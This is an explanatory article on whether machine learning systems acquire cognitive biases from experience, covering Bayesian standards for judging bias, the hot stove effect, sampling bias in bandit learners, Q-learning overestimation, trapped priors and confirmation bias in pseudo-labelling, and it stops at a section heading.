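# Can machine learning systems acquire harmful cognitive biases from experience, and what would the evidence look like?

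## What an acquired cognitive bias is, and what would prove one

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard for weighing evidence or making choices. The psychologist Ward Edwards and his students began studying such errors experimentally in the 1960s (Benjamin, 2018, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*), and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this research famous in the following decade. The basic method was to give people problems with known right answers and see whether their mistakes ran in one direction. Machine learning systems also turn evidence into judgements, and researchers who give them similar problems often find one-directional mistakes too. Usually nobody designed these mistakes into the system. They might come from its training data, what it met in use, its architecture, or the experimenter's wording of the question.

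An acquired cognitive bias is one that a system has because of its training or later experience, and would not have if that training or experience had been different. Acquired biases are hard to study because no amount of observing a biased system shows what the same system would have done with a different history.

### How a system learns from experience

A neural network's output for a given input is determined by its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. In training, an algorithm runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Sometimes there is no right output, only a score for how well things went, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is called learning from reward. After enough of these steps, the developers normally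 freeze the weights and deploy the system. It then stops learning in this sense, although its owner may later retrain it on records of its own decisions.

Developers train language models in several stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training then rewards the kind of response that human raters, or a second model that imitates them, prefer. Many developers add a stage that rewards correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a bias in the finished model could have originated in any of them.

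Experience can also change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights, because the behaviour depends on everything in the current input, including the earlier conversation, documents and the results of the model's own actions. Researchers call this in-context learning. The change ends when someone clears the input, unless the product saves notes and feeds them back in next time. A bias formed in context may therefore disappear with the conversation, whereas a bias in the weights reaches every user of the model.

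### Other things that go by the name of bias

The word "bias" has at least three other meanings in this field, which *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) usefully distinguishes.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner generalise. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, so a learner needs an assumption beyond the points themselves to choose one. A classifier that assumes neighbouring points belong to the same group has an inductive bias, and so does a model that assumes straight-line relationships. Fabi and Hagendorff repeat a point from the 1980s that a learner with no such assumptions could not generalise beyond its training examples. Inductive bias is therefore not a defect in itself, though a particular assumption may suit a problem badly.

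In statistics, an estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. Statisticians often accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, which is how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and noise that no method can remove, so a crude, biased method can predict more accurately than a flexible, unbiased one with high variance.

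Bias can also mean unfair treatment of groups of people, as it does in most newspaper articles. Evidence of unfair treatment is not evidence of cognitive bias, because a lender's model may estimate every applicant's risk accurately and still pass on the effects of past discrimination. Nor is cognitive bias evidence of unfair treatment, since a model may misjudge evidence in the same way for everybody.

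### Built in, copied, or acquired some other way

Some biases are present before a system has seen any data. Language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle, and much of the literature attributes this to training or to the way the models encode position. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) tested an untrained network, using the 24-layer architecture of a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, with random weights, and computed how strongly the input at each of 2,048 positions influenced the final output. Influence was already high at both ends and low in the middle, and removing the position encoding barely changed this. The architecture produces this pattern because each position can draw only on earlier positions, so the earliest text reaches the output by many more routes through the layers than later text does. The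 last position has a direct route to the output, because every layer also passes its input straight through.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to the same features of the architecture, and its theory closely matches the measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Chowdhury notes that influence on the output is not the same as accuracy in retrieving facts. His result shows a built-in bias in which parts of the input influence the output, and makes a built-in bias in the answers themselves likely.

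A copied bias reproduces a pattern already present in human text or labels. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B (both some way behind current models) a report of an invented experiment in which people accepted or refused coin-toss gambles. In one version the people were loss averse, giving losses more weight than equal gains, and in the other they leaned towards taking the gamble. The models then chose whether to take the same gambles. After the loss-averse report, Qwen's choices implied that a loss counted 1.74 times as much as an equal gain, compared with about 0.93 times after the other report. GPT-4o moved less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of people in the report, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

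Another study in the same paper used abstracts of real meta-analyses of loss aversion. GPT-4o's figure was 1.79 after the abstract reporting the strongest effect and 1.04 after the one reporting almost none. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling. But the prompt in this study told the models to answer using only the text supplied, so following that instruction explains the result about as well as mimicry does. The study with the invented experiment has no such instruction and is better evidence. In both studies, the copying happened within a single prompt, so neither shows that training on such reports would leave a lasting habit.

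The remaining acquired biases come from experience that doesn't involve imitating humans. One example is the hot stove effect, in which a learner has bad luck with its first few tries of a good option, stops trying it, and so never corrects its low estimate of the option's value. The same learner would not have the bias if it had better luck at the start.

A bias can belong to more than one of these categories. When Chowdhury compared the untrained network with its pretrained version, both had the high ends and low middle, but the trained network also had sharp local spikes. When he joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents (a token is a word or a piece of one), the spikes fell on the joins. The trained model's uneven use of its input therefore comes partly from its architecture and partly from training. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also attributes this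 unevenness to both the architecture and the training data. The hot stove effect likewise depends on both experience and design. It occurs when a learner has bad luck and its learning rule stops trying options after bad results, so changing either the luck or the rule would prevent it.

A resemblance to human error doesn't prove that a model copied the error from people, either. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had language models choose repeatedly between options and learn from the outcomes. The models' overall choice rates resembled people's, but their choices after particular outcomes did not. The models relied heavily on the most recent outcomes, while people's choices follow a different pattern.

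### The standard for weighing evidence

Nobody can call a judgement biased without some idea of the right one. For updating on evidence the usual standard is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and putting a weight on each term gives a description that covers many kinds of error at once:

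log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

In correct updating, a and b both equal 1. If a is below 1, the judge gives the prior too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. If b is below 1, the judge moves too little in response to evidence, which psychologists call conservatism. The economist David Grether introduced this formulation in 1980, and Benjamin organises his review of the human experiments around it.

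Suppose that 1% of the payments passing through a bank are fraudulent, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 9. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent and set off 90 alarms, while 9,900 are honest and set off 990. So 90 alarms in 1,080 are genuine, or 8.3%. The formula gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 99 times 9 make 1 to 11. Here is what happens to the judgement when the weights are off:

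| Weight on prior (a) | Weight on evidence (b) | Judged probability of fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.2% |

Benjamin points out that base-rate neglect and conservatism are compatible, and that human subjects on the whole show both. The last row matters because people sometimes treat the two as opposites, and so count evidence for one as evidence against the other.

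A single answer is not enough to determine both weights. A judge who reports 47.5% may underweight the prior, with a = 0.5, or may weight the prior correctly but overweight the alarm, with b of about 2.05. The experimenter has to vary the prior and the strength of the evidence separately, then fit both weights to all the answers by regression. When the prior odds are even, the first term is zero, so any error comes from how the judge weighs the evidence. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, estimates the two weights this way, adding a constant to account for any fixed lean towards one answer.

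Benjamin says explicitly that the weights describe errors but do not explain them. They can also miss some errors. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) considers a learner who must also correct for how common the cue is, and who may do so only partly. When the learner compares two outcomes after the same cue, the term for the cue's frequency is the same on both sides and cancels, so a regression on the odds cannot detect this error, however large it is.

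### Where the standard is open to dispute

Exact Bayesian calculation is often out of reach, and approximations may be the best that a limited machine or brain can do. Fabi and Hagendorff make a stronger claim, taken from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that under real uncertainty, simple rules that ignore much of the information can predict better than elaborate ones because they have less variance. They recommend building human-like biases into machines. Their argument has some force where data are scarce or the world keeps changing, but it hardly applies to a bank that has millions of past payments and knows its fraud rate.

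Unequal costs can also make a sensible policy look like a biased belief. In the example, the odds that a flagged payment is honest are 11 to 1. If a missed fraud costs the bank more than eleven times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, the bank should block every flagged payment, even though most are honest. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) summarises a similar theory from evolutionary psychology, error management theory, which holds that people lean towards the less harmful mistake even when that makes mistakes more frequent. An observer who sees only the blocked payments cannot tell a biased belief from a sensible policy, so it helps to ask for the probability of fraud separately from the decision.

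The prior may be uncertain. For example, a payment may come from a new customer, at night, from abroad, and each of those facts puts it in a class with its own fraud rate. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a related objection in the debate over human base-rate neglect. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), he distinguishes between being permitted and being required to set one's probability equal to a base rate, and allows that a reasonable person may have no precise probability at all. An experiment can use Bayes' theorem to show that someone made an error only if it has established which prior that person ought to hold.

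Asking subjects for their own prior solves part of this problem but introduces measurement error. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), subjects looked at a grid, formed a prior and reported it. Noise in those reports would bias the estimated weight on the prior towards zero, which would look like base-rate neglect. The analysis corrects for this noise by using the actual prior, which the experimenters knew.

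Doubt about the evidence has a similar effect. A judge who suspects that the alarm is less reliable than the manual states should update less than the stated likelihood ratio implies, and will look conservative to anyone who trusts the manual. The Bayesian standard is still worth keeping, and there are reasons for it beyond convention. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) sets out four axioms that Bayesian updating satisfies, and finds that Grether's weighted rule violates one of them. But to apply the standard, the experimenter has to state the priors, the reliability of the evidence and the costs, and make sure that the system under test has the same information.

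### Six tests

The claim that a system has a harmful acquired bias combines several claims, and a study can establish some of them without addressing the others.

| Test | What passes | What fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The right answer follows from stated priors, evidence and costs | The system merely disagrees with a person or with an unstated norm |
| Regularity | Errors run the same way over many cases, by more than chance variation | One striking transcript, or an effect that reverses when the training is repeated |
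| Cause | Copies of one system with different histories differ in the bias | A single finished system shows the bias |
| Rival explanations | The effect survives new wording, reordered answers and fresh test items, and does not merely reproduce human data | The effect follows answer "A", one phrasing or a famous textbook problem |
| Persistence | Contrary evidence removes the bias more slowly than the standard allows, or never | The error fades as fast as it should |
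| Cost | Accuracy or reward falls, or people come to harm, compared with the same system without the bias | The distortion changes no decision, or improves the results |

Regularity is hard to establish because training involves chance. The order of the examples and the starting values of some weights depend on a random seed, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce slightly different models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained each of their models three times with different seeds to see how much the bias scores varied by chance. Each score is the difference between the average answers to neutral questions and to loaded versions of them, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. To measure anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after first mentioning 74%. They used a thousand such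 test cases for most biases, so one odd scenario could not determine the score.

The cause test is the most demanding. The ideal experiment would pretrain one architecture on two bodies of text that differ only in the suspected cause, then treat both models identically. Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining the same model on different corpora "costly and unrealistic", so they varied the later stage instead, training each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets. This shows what the instruction data do to a given base model. It is less informative about a bias that stays with the base model whichever instructions follow, because their two main base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text. Such a bias might be acquired from the text or built into the architecture. The ideal experiment takes little compute with small networks, which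 is a good reason to care about results on them.

A bias copied from humans is still acquired, but copying competes with the more specific claim that the system's own experience generated the distortion. Ruling out copying takes either training data without the human pattern or a task that human writing does not cover. A language model may also have memorised the test items, because the classic problems from the psychology of judgement appear, with commentary, throughout the text such models train on. It may then reproduce the famous answer without any general tendency toward the bias. Answer position is easier to control for, by putting the biased answer first in half of the trials.

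How evidence is presented can matter as much as its content. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the results of coin tosses, either as a written-out sequence or as a count of heads and tails. For an ideal observer, the two are the same evidence. The team then supplied new tosses and measured how many of them carried the same weight as the old evidence for each model. Sixty-four old tosses should carry the same weight as 64 new ones. When presented as a sequence, they carried the weight of between 20 and 53 new tosses, depending on the model, and when presented as a count, between 9 and 151. An experimenter who used only sequences would therefore report that models give old evidence too little weight, while one who used only counts might find that the same model gives it too much. Larger models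 did no better. When the models first reasoned and wrote the counts down, however, the figure was between 58 and 67 for either form, so much of the apparent misweighing seems to have come from not doing the arithmetic.

The same experiment shows why persistence needs its own test, since a current estimate doesn't reveal how much new evidence will change it. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty both put the chance of heads at 50%. If both started with no preference among the possible rates, one more head moves the first person to 60% and the second to 51%. In five of the six models that Li and colleagues ran on their own machines, responses to the same sixteen new tosses differed by factors of 1.6 to 2.5 between sequences and counts that had produced matching estimates.

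The worrying case is a false belief that persists despite plenty of experience that should have corrected it. Slow change alone doesn't prove a bias, since a belief backed by a lot of evidence should change slowly. One form of persistent false belief is a trapped prior, which is so strong that it shapes how the learner interprets contrary evidence. Another is what Rich and Gureckis call a learning trap. They used computer simulation to show how selective attention can lead a learner into such a trap, then found in experiments that people robustly fall into it, even with interventions meant to help.

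How much a bias costs depends on how the system is used. In the bank example, if a missed fraud costs five times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, blocking makes sense only when the probability of fraud is above one in six. A judge who correctly puts that probability at 8.3% lets the flagged payments through and misses 90 frauds, which cost five units each, or 450 units in total. A judge with base-rate neglect puts it at 47.5%, blocks them all, and turns away 990 honest payments, at a cost of 990 units. If a missed fraud instead costs twenty times as much as a wrong block, the threshold falls to just under 5%. Both judges then block every flagged payment, so the bias adds no cost.

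### Sources of bias that people and machines share

Before the current language models existed, researchers already suspected that machines might acquire biases as people do. In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, Rich and Gureckis (2019) urged machine learning researchers to read the psychology of human error, arguing that many of the same limitations cause errors in both people and machines. They named three broad causes: small and incomplete datasets, learning from the results of one's own decisions, and biased processes of inference and evaluation.

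Their argument draws on two bodies of literature, and the likeness between them suggests where to look in a given machine but doesn't establish what one will find there. The causes also call for different experiments. If the cause is a small or lopsided sample, a learner with a fuller history should not have the bias, and the cause test will detect that. If the cause is the learner's inference, better data may not help, and the bias may turn out to be built in. Copying doesn't fit this scheme well, because a model trained on a vast and complete record of human judgements would still learn to make human mistakes, even if its inference from that record were perfectly sound.

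Learning from one's own decisions is unusual because the decisions affect what evidence the learner gets. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If early losses lead it to reject a whole class of applicants, it gets no more evidence about that class, so its estimate stays the same even if the losses were bad luck. A larger sample would normally correct the error, but the lender's refusals prevent it from collecting one.

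## Mathematical results: how sound-looking learning rules produce false beliefs

A lender that turns away a whole class of applicants after a few early losses shows the hot stove effect, named after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that learning from experience can by itself produce caution and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to temperament or culture. A learner that overrates an option keeps trying it and gets results that correct the estimate, but it gets no such results for an option it has dropped. Over time it becomes biased against risky options and new ones.

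These proofs have an advantage over experiments on trained models. The learner in a proof is not trained on human text and answers no questionnaire, so neither copying people nor question wording can explain its false beliefs.

### The hot stove effect in numbers

The original argument concerned learners that avoid an option altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends it to learners that merely try the option less often. Suppose an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if those two results average more than zero, and only once more otherwise. It then averages all its results. Across many such learners, these averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative.

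Suppose a learner's first two results average +1, so they sum to 2. The next ten results add nothing in expectation, so the expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. A learner whose first two results average −1 takes only one more result, so its expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad luck are equally common at the start, but good luck is diluted more because it is followed by ten results instead of one. When the mean of the first two results is above zero, it is 0.564 on average, and the later results shrink this to 0.094. When the mean is below zero, it is −0.564 on average, which shrinks only to −0.376. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall figure is their midpoint, −0.141.

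Denrell gives a formula for the whole family of such cases. The learner takes k samples, then h more if their average exceeds a cut-off c, or l more if it does not. With a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the expected final average is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

With the cut-off at zero, the bias grows in proportion to σ. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 5 takes it from −0.141 to −0.705, which is why risky options come off worst. The share of learners with a negative average barely moves, at 58.3%. (It should not move at all. An exact calculation gives 58.5% in both cases, so the small difference probably comes from simulation.)

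None of this depends on the normal distribution or on a sharp cut-off. The final average is a mixture of the early results and the later ones, and the weight on the early results is k divided by the total number of samples. Denrell's proof comes down to a short identity:

expected final average = true mean + covariance of (first average, weight on first average)

If the learner takes more samples after a better start, a high first average gets a low weight in the final average. The covariance between the first average and its weight is therefore negative, and the final average is too low in expectation. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, most learners also end below the true mean. The bias remains if the learner moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, as many machine learning algorithms do, instead of keeping a plain average.

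The theorem also implies that a learner that samples more after poor results will overestimate on average. A company that repeats a safety test only when its product does badly would make this error, as would one that stops testing once the average reaches a target. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) explains the stopping case in the same way as the hot stove effect, but with the direction of the bias reversed. A lucky early run reaches the target and ends the test, while after an unlucky one testing continues and the average moves back towards the true value.

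If a learner keeps sampling, its average converges on the true mean and the bias disappears. But if the learner in the example stops sampling after a bad start, its estimate never recovers. The same formula then gives a bias of −0.235, and about 68% of learners finish below zero.

### Learners that choose among several options

Machine learning systems usually choose among several options, such as which of five advertisements to show. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that the average result recorded for each option is too low in expectation if the rule for choosing meets two conditions. First, if the rule would pick an option given its record, it would also pick that option if its record were better and the same length. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's exact results do not affect which of the others it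 picks. The bias is zero only if the number of times the learner tries an option does not depend on that option's results.

Those conditions cover most of the standard methods. A greedy learner always picks the option with the highest average so far. An epsilon-greedy learner does the same but picks at random in a small share of rounds. Upper-confidence methods add a bonus to options the learner has tried only a few times, which makes it return to them.

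How long the bias lasts depends heavily on the method. In one set of simulations, Nie and colleagues used two options with true means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After eight rounds, the bias was −0.29 for the greedy learner and −0.25 for an epsilon-greedy learner that chose at random a tenth of the time. After a thousand rounds, the greedy learner's bias was still −0.2, while epsilon-greedy learners have almost none in long runs. With an upper-confidence method, the estimate for the best option soon became accurate, although inferior options could remain underrated. Underrating them does little harm because the learner is right to avoid them, but the greedy learner's error can do great harm because it may settle on the inferior option for good.

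Exploration, then, largely removes the harmful part of the hot stove effect, but it has drawbacks. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias against risky and new options, but also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor. A hospital or a lender may have good reasons not to explore, since each exploratory choice affects a patient or puts money at risk.

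For someone who only wants accurate estimates, Nie and colleagues describe another remedy: take two independent results each time, using one to decide what to try next and the other to estimate the option's value. The estimates are then unbiased, because luck that influences the choice never enters them. But discarding half of the data makes them noisier, and this raised the mean squared error by 1% to 35% in short simulations. A more elaborate correction, which works backwards from the known choice rule, left at most 18% of the original bias in those simulations and also reduced the error. However, it needs extra randomness in the choices during data collection, so it cannot correct data that have already been collected without it.

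### Whether the fault lies in the learner or its sample

A learner that takes plain averages gives three results as much credence as twelve. This might explain the whole problem, so Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, which gives less credence to small samples. Suppose the learner knows that the options' true means are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. If single results also have a variance of 1, the learner multiplies an average of three results by 3/4 and an average of twelve by 12/13. The correction is therefore largest for averages from small samples, which contain most of the uncorrected bad luck.

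That is exactly enough to remove the bias on average. For any distributions, the mean belief over all Bayesian learners and all the options they might meet equals the mean of the prior. This is because a Bayesian's current belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold later, so no plan for gathering more evidence can predictably raise or lower it.

Most of these Bayesian learners still end up believing that their option is below the mean of zero, although they know that only half of all options are. With the same rule of ten more samples after a good start and one more after a bad one, 53.4% end with a negative belief, rising to 57.7% when single results have a variance of 5. The average belief remains correct because negative beliefs are based on fewer results and are therefore closer to zero, while the less common positive beliefs are further from it.

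This Bayesian has no cognitive bias. It draws the correct conclusion from its data, and the skew comes from which results it collected. The learner that takes plain averages has the same lopsided sample, but it also departs from the standard by giving small samples too much weight. Someone looking only at the beliefs would find a pessimistic majority in both groups. Denrell similarly argues that a firm may underrate a university's graduates because it hired few of them after a bad experience, even if it judged the ones it had without prejudice.

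A learner that misweighs small samples needs a better estimation rule, but a Bayesian with a lopsided sample already has the right rule and can improve only by getting more evidence. A second system that uses the learner's records needs to see the number of results behind each average so that it can discount a low score based on three results more than one based on a hundred. Denrell cites online reviews, where buyers avoid badly reviewed products and so write few new reviews of them.

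Even the Bayesian can look biased when an experimenter picks an unrepresentative case. If the prior is centred on zero and the true mean is 5, the Bayesian's expected belief after a single result is 2.5. That is a large error for this option, but it is the correct response given the prior. A test built entirely from extreme cases would therefore make every good Bayesian look too conservative, which is another reason to state the prior before calling an answer wrong.

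### Overestimating whatever looks best

The hot stove effect makes the estimate of each option too low, but many learning systems also overestimate the option that looks best. For example, two options might both be worth 0, with unbiased estimates whose errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate then averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, because picking the higher one favors upward errors. The overestimate grows with the number of options.

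Both errors can occur in the same small data set. Nie and colleagues analyse a learner that tries each of two options once, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, choosing option A if they tie. Suppose that each option succeeds half of the time, with a success scoring 1 and a failure 0. The four possible starts are equally likely:

| First results (A, B) | Third trial | Expected final average, A | Expected final average, B | Expected higher average |
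| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | A | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Both options have a true value of 0.5. Each option's average is too low by 0.0625, but the higher of the two averages is too high by 0.1875. A researcher who checked the same option over many runs would report pessimism, while one who checked whichever option had the higher average in each run would report optimism.

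The second error does the most damage in Q-learning, a widely used method of learning from reward. A Q-learning system estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After taking an action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it received plus the value of the new situation (usually discounted a little, because future reward counts for less). It takes that value to be the highest estimate among the actions now available. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and each update passes the excess back to earlier situations.

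Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main cause of the failures researchers had when combining Q-learning with neural networks. They showed that if the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the overestimate in one update can reach γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions and γ is the discount. With ε = 1 and no discounting, this is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

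Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that errors from any source can make the highest estimate too high. Suppose that all m actions in a situation have the same true value, and that the estimates are right on average but not all correct. If their mean squared error is C, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds even if the world is deterministic and the errors are correlated. Every system that is still learning has some errors, so the conditions are easy to meet.

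They then measured the effect in DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning. They compared the network's estimates with the rewards it later collected and found overestimation in all 49 games. They also tested Double DQN, which changes one part of the learning rule. One set of weights picks the action with the highest estimated value in the next situation, and an older copy of the weights estimates that action's value. An error that inflates an action's value under one set is then less likely to inflate it under the other. The same principle applies when an option's value is estimated from results that weren't used to choose it.

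Double DQN overestimated less than DQN and played better. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When play began from positions taken from a human expert's games, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, even though Double DQN used settings tuned for DQN. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, two games with extreme overestimation, DQN's scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply. This is good evidence that overestimation harmed play, because the two systems differed only in how they computed the value of the next situation. However, DQN played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate, and Double DQN did worse than DQN in some games, including Centipede, where it scored 21% compared with DQN's 63%.

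Overestimation does harm when it is larger for some actions than for others, because it then leads the system to prefer the wrong situations. Overestimating every action equally would not change any decision. The overestimation also doesn't encourage useful exploration, because it appears after the system has updated its estimates and isn't directed at the actions whose values are most uncertain.

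The tendency to overestimate is best classed as built in, since it follows from the learning rule whenever experience leaves some error. Experience determines which actions the system overrates, and by how much. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial cure, and van Hasselt and colleagues had already noted one reason. The second set of weights is a periodic copy of the first, so just after each copy the two are identical and the old rule applies again.

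### Trapped priors

In the hot stove effect, the learner never receives the evidence that would correct its false belief. A trapped prior is more troubling because the learner receives that evidence but fails to use it. The usual example is a phobia, such as when someone terrified of dogs spends an hour in a room with a calm one. The dog does nothing alarming, but because the person expects danger, the hour still feels frightening, and they leave more afraid than before. On this account, emotion makes the problem worse but isn't essential to it, so a program with no feelings might have it too.

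The strength of a prior belief can't explain why good experiences with dogs would make a learner more afraid of them. If friendly behaviour is less common among dangerous dogs than among safe ones, its likelihood ratio is below 1, and multiplying the odds of danger by that ratio lowers them. A very strong prior makes the change small but can't reverse it, and only a prior of exactly 0 or 1 prevents any change. (A computer that rounds its probabilities could reach such a value by accident.) A learner that becomes more afraid after good experiences must therefore be departing from Bayes' theorem somewhere, and the account is incomplete without an explanation of where.

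A learner may give its prior too much weight. Suppose the prior odds that a dog is dangerous are 9 to 1, and friendly behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The correct posterior odds are 3 to 1. A learner that raises its prior odds to the power 1.5 before multiplying by the likelihood ratio gets 27 × 1/3, or 9 to 1, so its belief doesn't change. With any higher power, it becomes more certain of danger after meeting a friendly dog. This would keep a false belief from being corrected, but the human experiments that Benjamin reviewed mostly found the opposite error, base-rate neglect.

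A more ordinary mistake produces the same result. Suppose a program classifies dogs as dangerous or safe and keeps a tally. It has classified nine of ten past dogs as dangerous, so it starts with a base rate of 90%. A new dog behaves in a friendly way, again with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The program applies Bayes' theorem correctly and calculates a 75% probability that this dog is dangerous. If it then records the more likely label, "dangerous", the tally rises to 10 out of 11, or 90.9%, even though the dog's behavior was evidence against danger. Recording the probability instead lowers the tally to 9.75 out of 11, or 88.6%.

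The gap widens as more dogs arrive that behave in the same way:

| What the program records | Base rate at the start | After 1 friendly dog | After 10 friendly dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label | 90% | 90.9% | 95% |
| The probability | 90% | 88.6% | 77% |

The program that records labels also has a tipping point at a base rate of 75%, above which it labels a friendly dog dangerous given this evidence. Had it started with seven dangerous dogs out of ten, it would have put the new dog's chance of being dangerous at 44%, recorded "safe", and lowered its base rate to 63.6%. Two copies of the program with slightly different early histories, one above 75% and one below, would therefore give the same dogs opposite labels, and their base rates would move further apart with each dog. This meets the definition of an acquired bias, and the bias persists against evidence that should remove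 it.

An experimenter could easily miss the fault. If the program is given a 90% base rate of dangerous dogs and shown a friendly one, it outputs a 75% probability that the dog is dangerous, which is correct. If the experimenter used many such questions to estimate how much weight the program gives its prior and the evidence, both weights would equal 1, the correct value. The error occurs afterwards, when the program stores its own verdict as if someone had checked the dog. A test can find this error only by following the program through a sequence of cases.

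### Classifiers that train on their own labels

Some machine learning methods come close to this program by design. Labelled images cost more than unlabelled ones, so a developer may train a classifier on a few labelled images, let it guess labels for the rest, and then train it further on those guesses, called pseudo-labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a simple version of the method overfits to its own wrong guesses, a problem they call confirmation bias. This can happen without any preference for agreeable evidence, because the classifier is trained on its wrong guesses as if they were correct labels.

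The arithmetic of the dog example suggests recording probabilities instead of firm labels, and Arazo and colleagues do use such soft labels. They also recommend training on blends of pairs of images with correspondingly blended labels, a technique called mixup, and including a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. Soft labels will probably fall short by themselves. Each friendly dog provided new evidence from outside the program, whereas a pseudo-label contains only the classifier's existing estimate for that image. If a classifier estimates a probability of 75% and that figure is wrong, training on the estimate will not correct it. True labels provide outside evidence that can correct the error.

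Early training also seems to matter here, much as the program depended on its early history. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures the problem by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and finds it more severe when there are fewer true labels. Adding extra pseudo-labels, obtained by grouping similar images, helped most early in training, and the paper suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong labels may happen then. Improving the early labels improved the finished classifier, which is the kind of comparison the cause test requires.

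Self-labelling can still be worthwhile. With their safeguards, Arazo and colleagues got the best results reported up to then on several standard image datasets. A classifier that is mostly right gains more from thousands of correct guesses than it loses from the wrong ones. Whether self-labelling does harm depends on how accurate the classifier is at the start and how many outside labels it keeps receiving.

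### When the true explanation is not on the list

A learner can also get stuck in a false belief while applying Bayes' theorem correctly at every step. The theorem only divides belief among the hypotheses the learner considers, and no real system can consider every possible hypothesis. Suppose a learner considers only two: dogs are dangerous and show it, in which case one dog in ten will seem calm, or dogs are dangerous and hide it, in which case seven in ten will. It starts with 50% belief in each. After one calm dog, its belief that dogs hide their danger rises to 87.5%, and more calm dogs raise it further. Its belief that dogs are dangerous stays at 100% throughout, because it has no hypothesis in which they are safe.

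This answers the objection more clearly than the loose idea of an overwhelming prior does. The learner always updates in the right direction between the hypotheses it has, but it goes wrong because it counts evidence for the missing hypothesis toward the closest one available. In principle it could detect the problem, since if dogs hid their danger seven times in ten, the probability of seeing 20 calm dogs in a row would be less than one in a thousand. A system that checks how well its best hypothesis fits, and looks for new ones when the fit is poor, would eventually correct the false belief. But a substitute that explains the data tolerably well can persist for a long time, particularly when the data are noisy.

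These traps need different remedies. A program that stores its verdicts as facts needs a better record of its uncertainty, or occasional checks by someone else. A learner whose list of hypotheses omits the correct one could fail even with perfect records. More evidence of the same sort only strengthens its belief in the wrong explanation until something prompts it to add hypotheses.

### How large and how common the effects are

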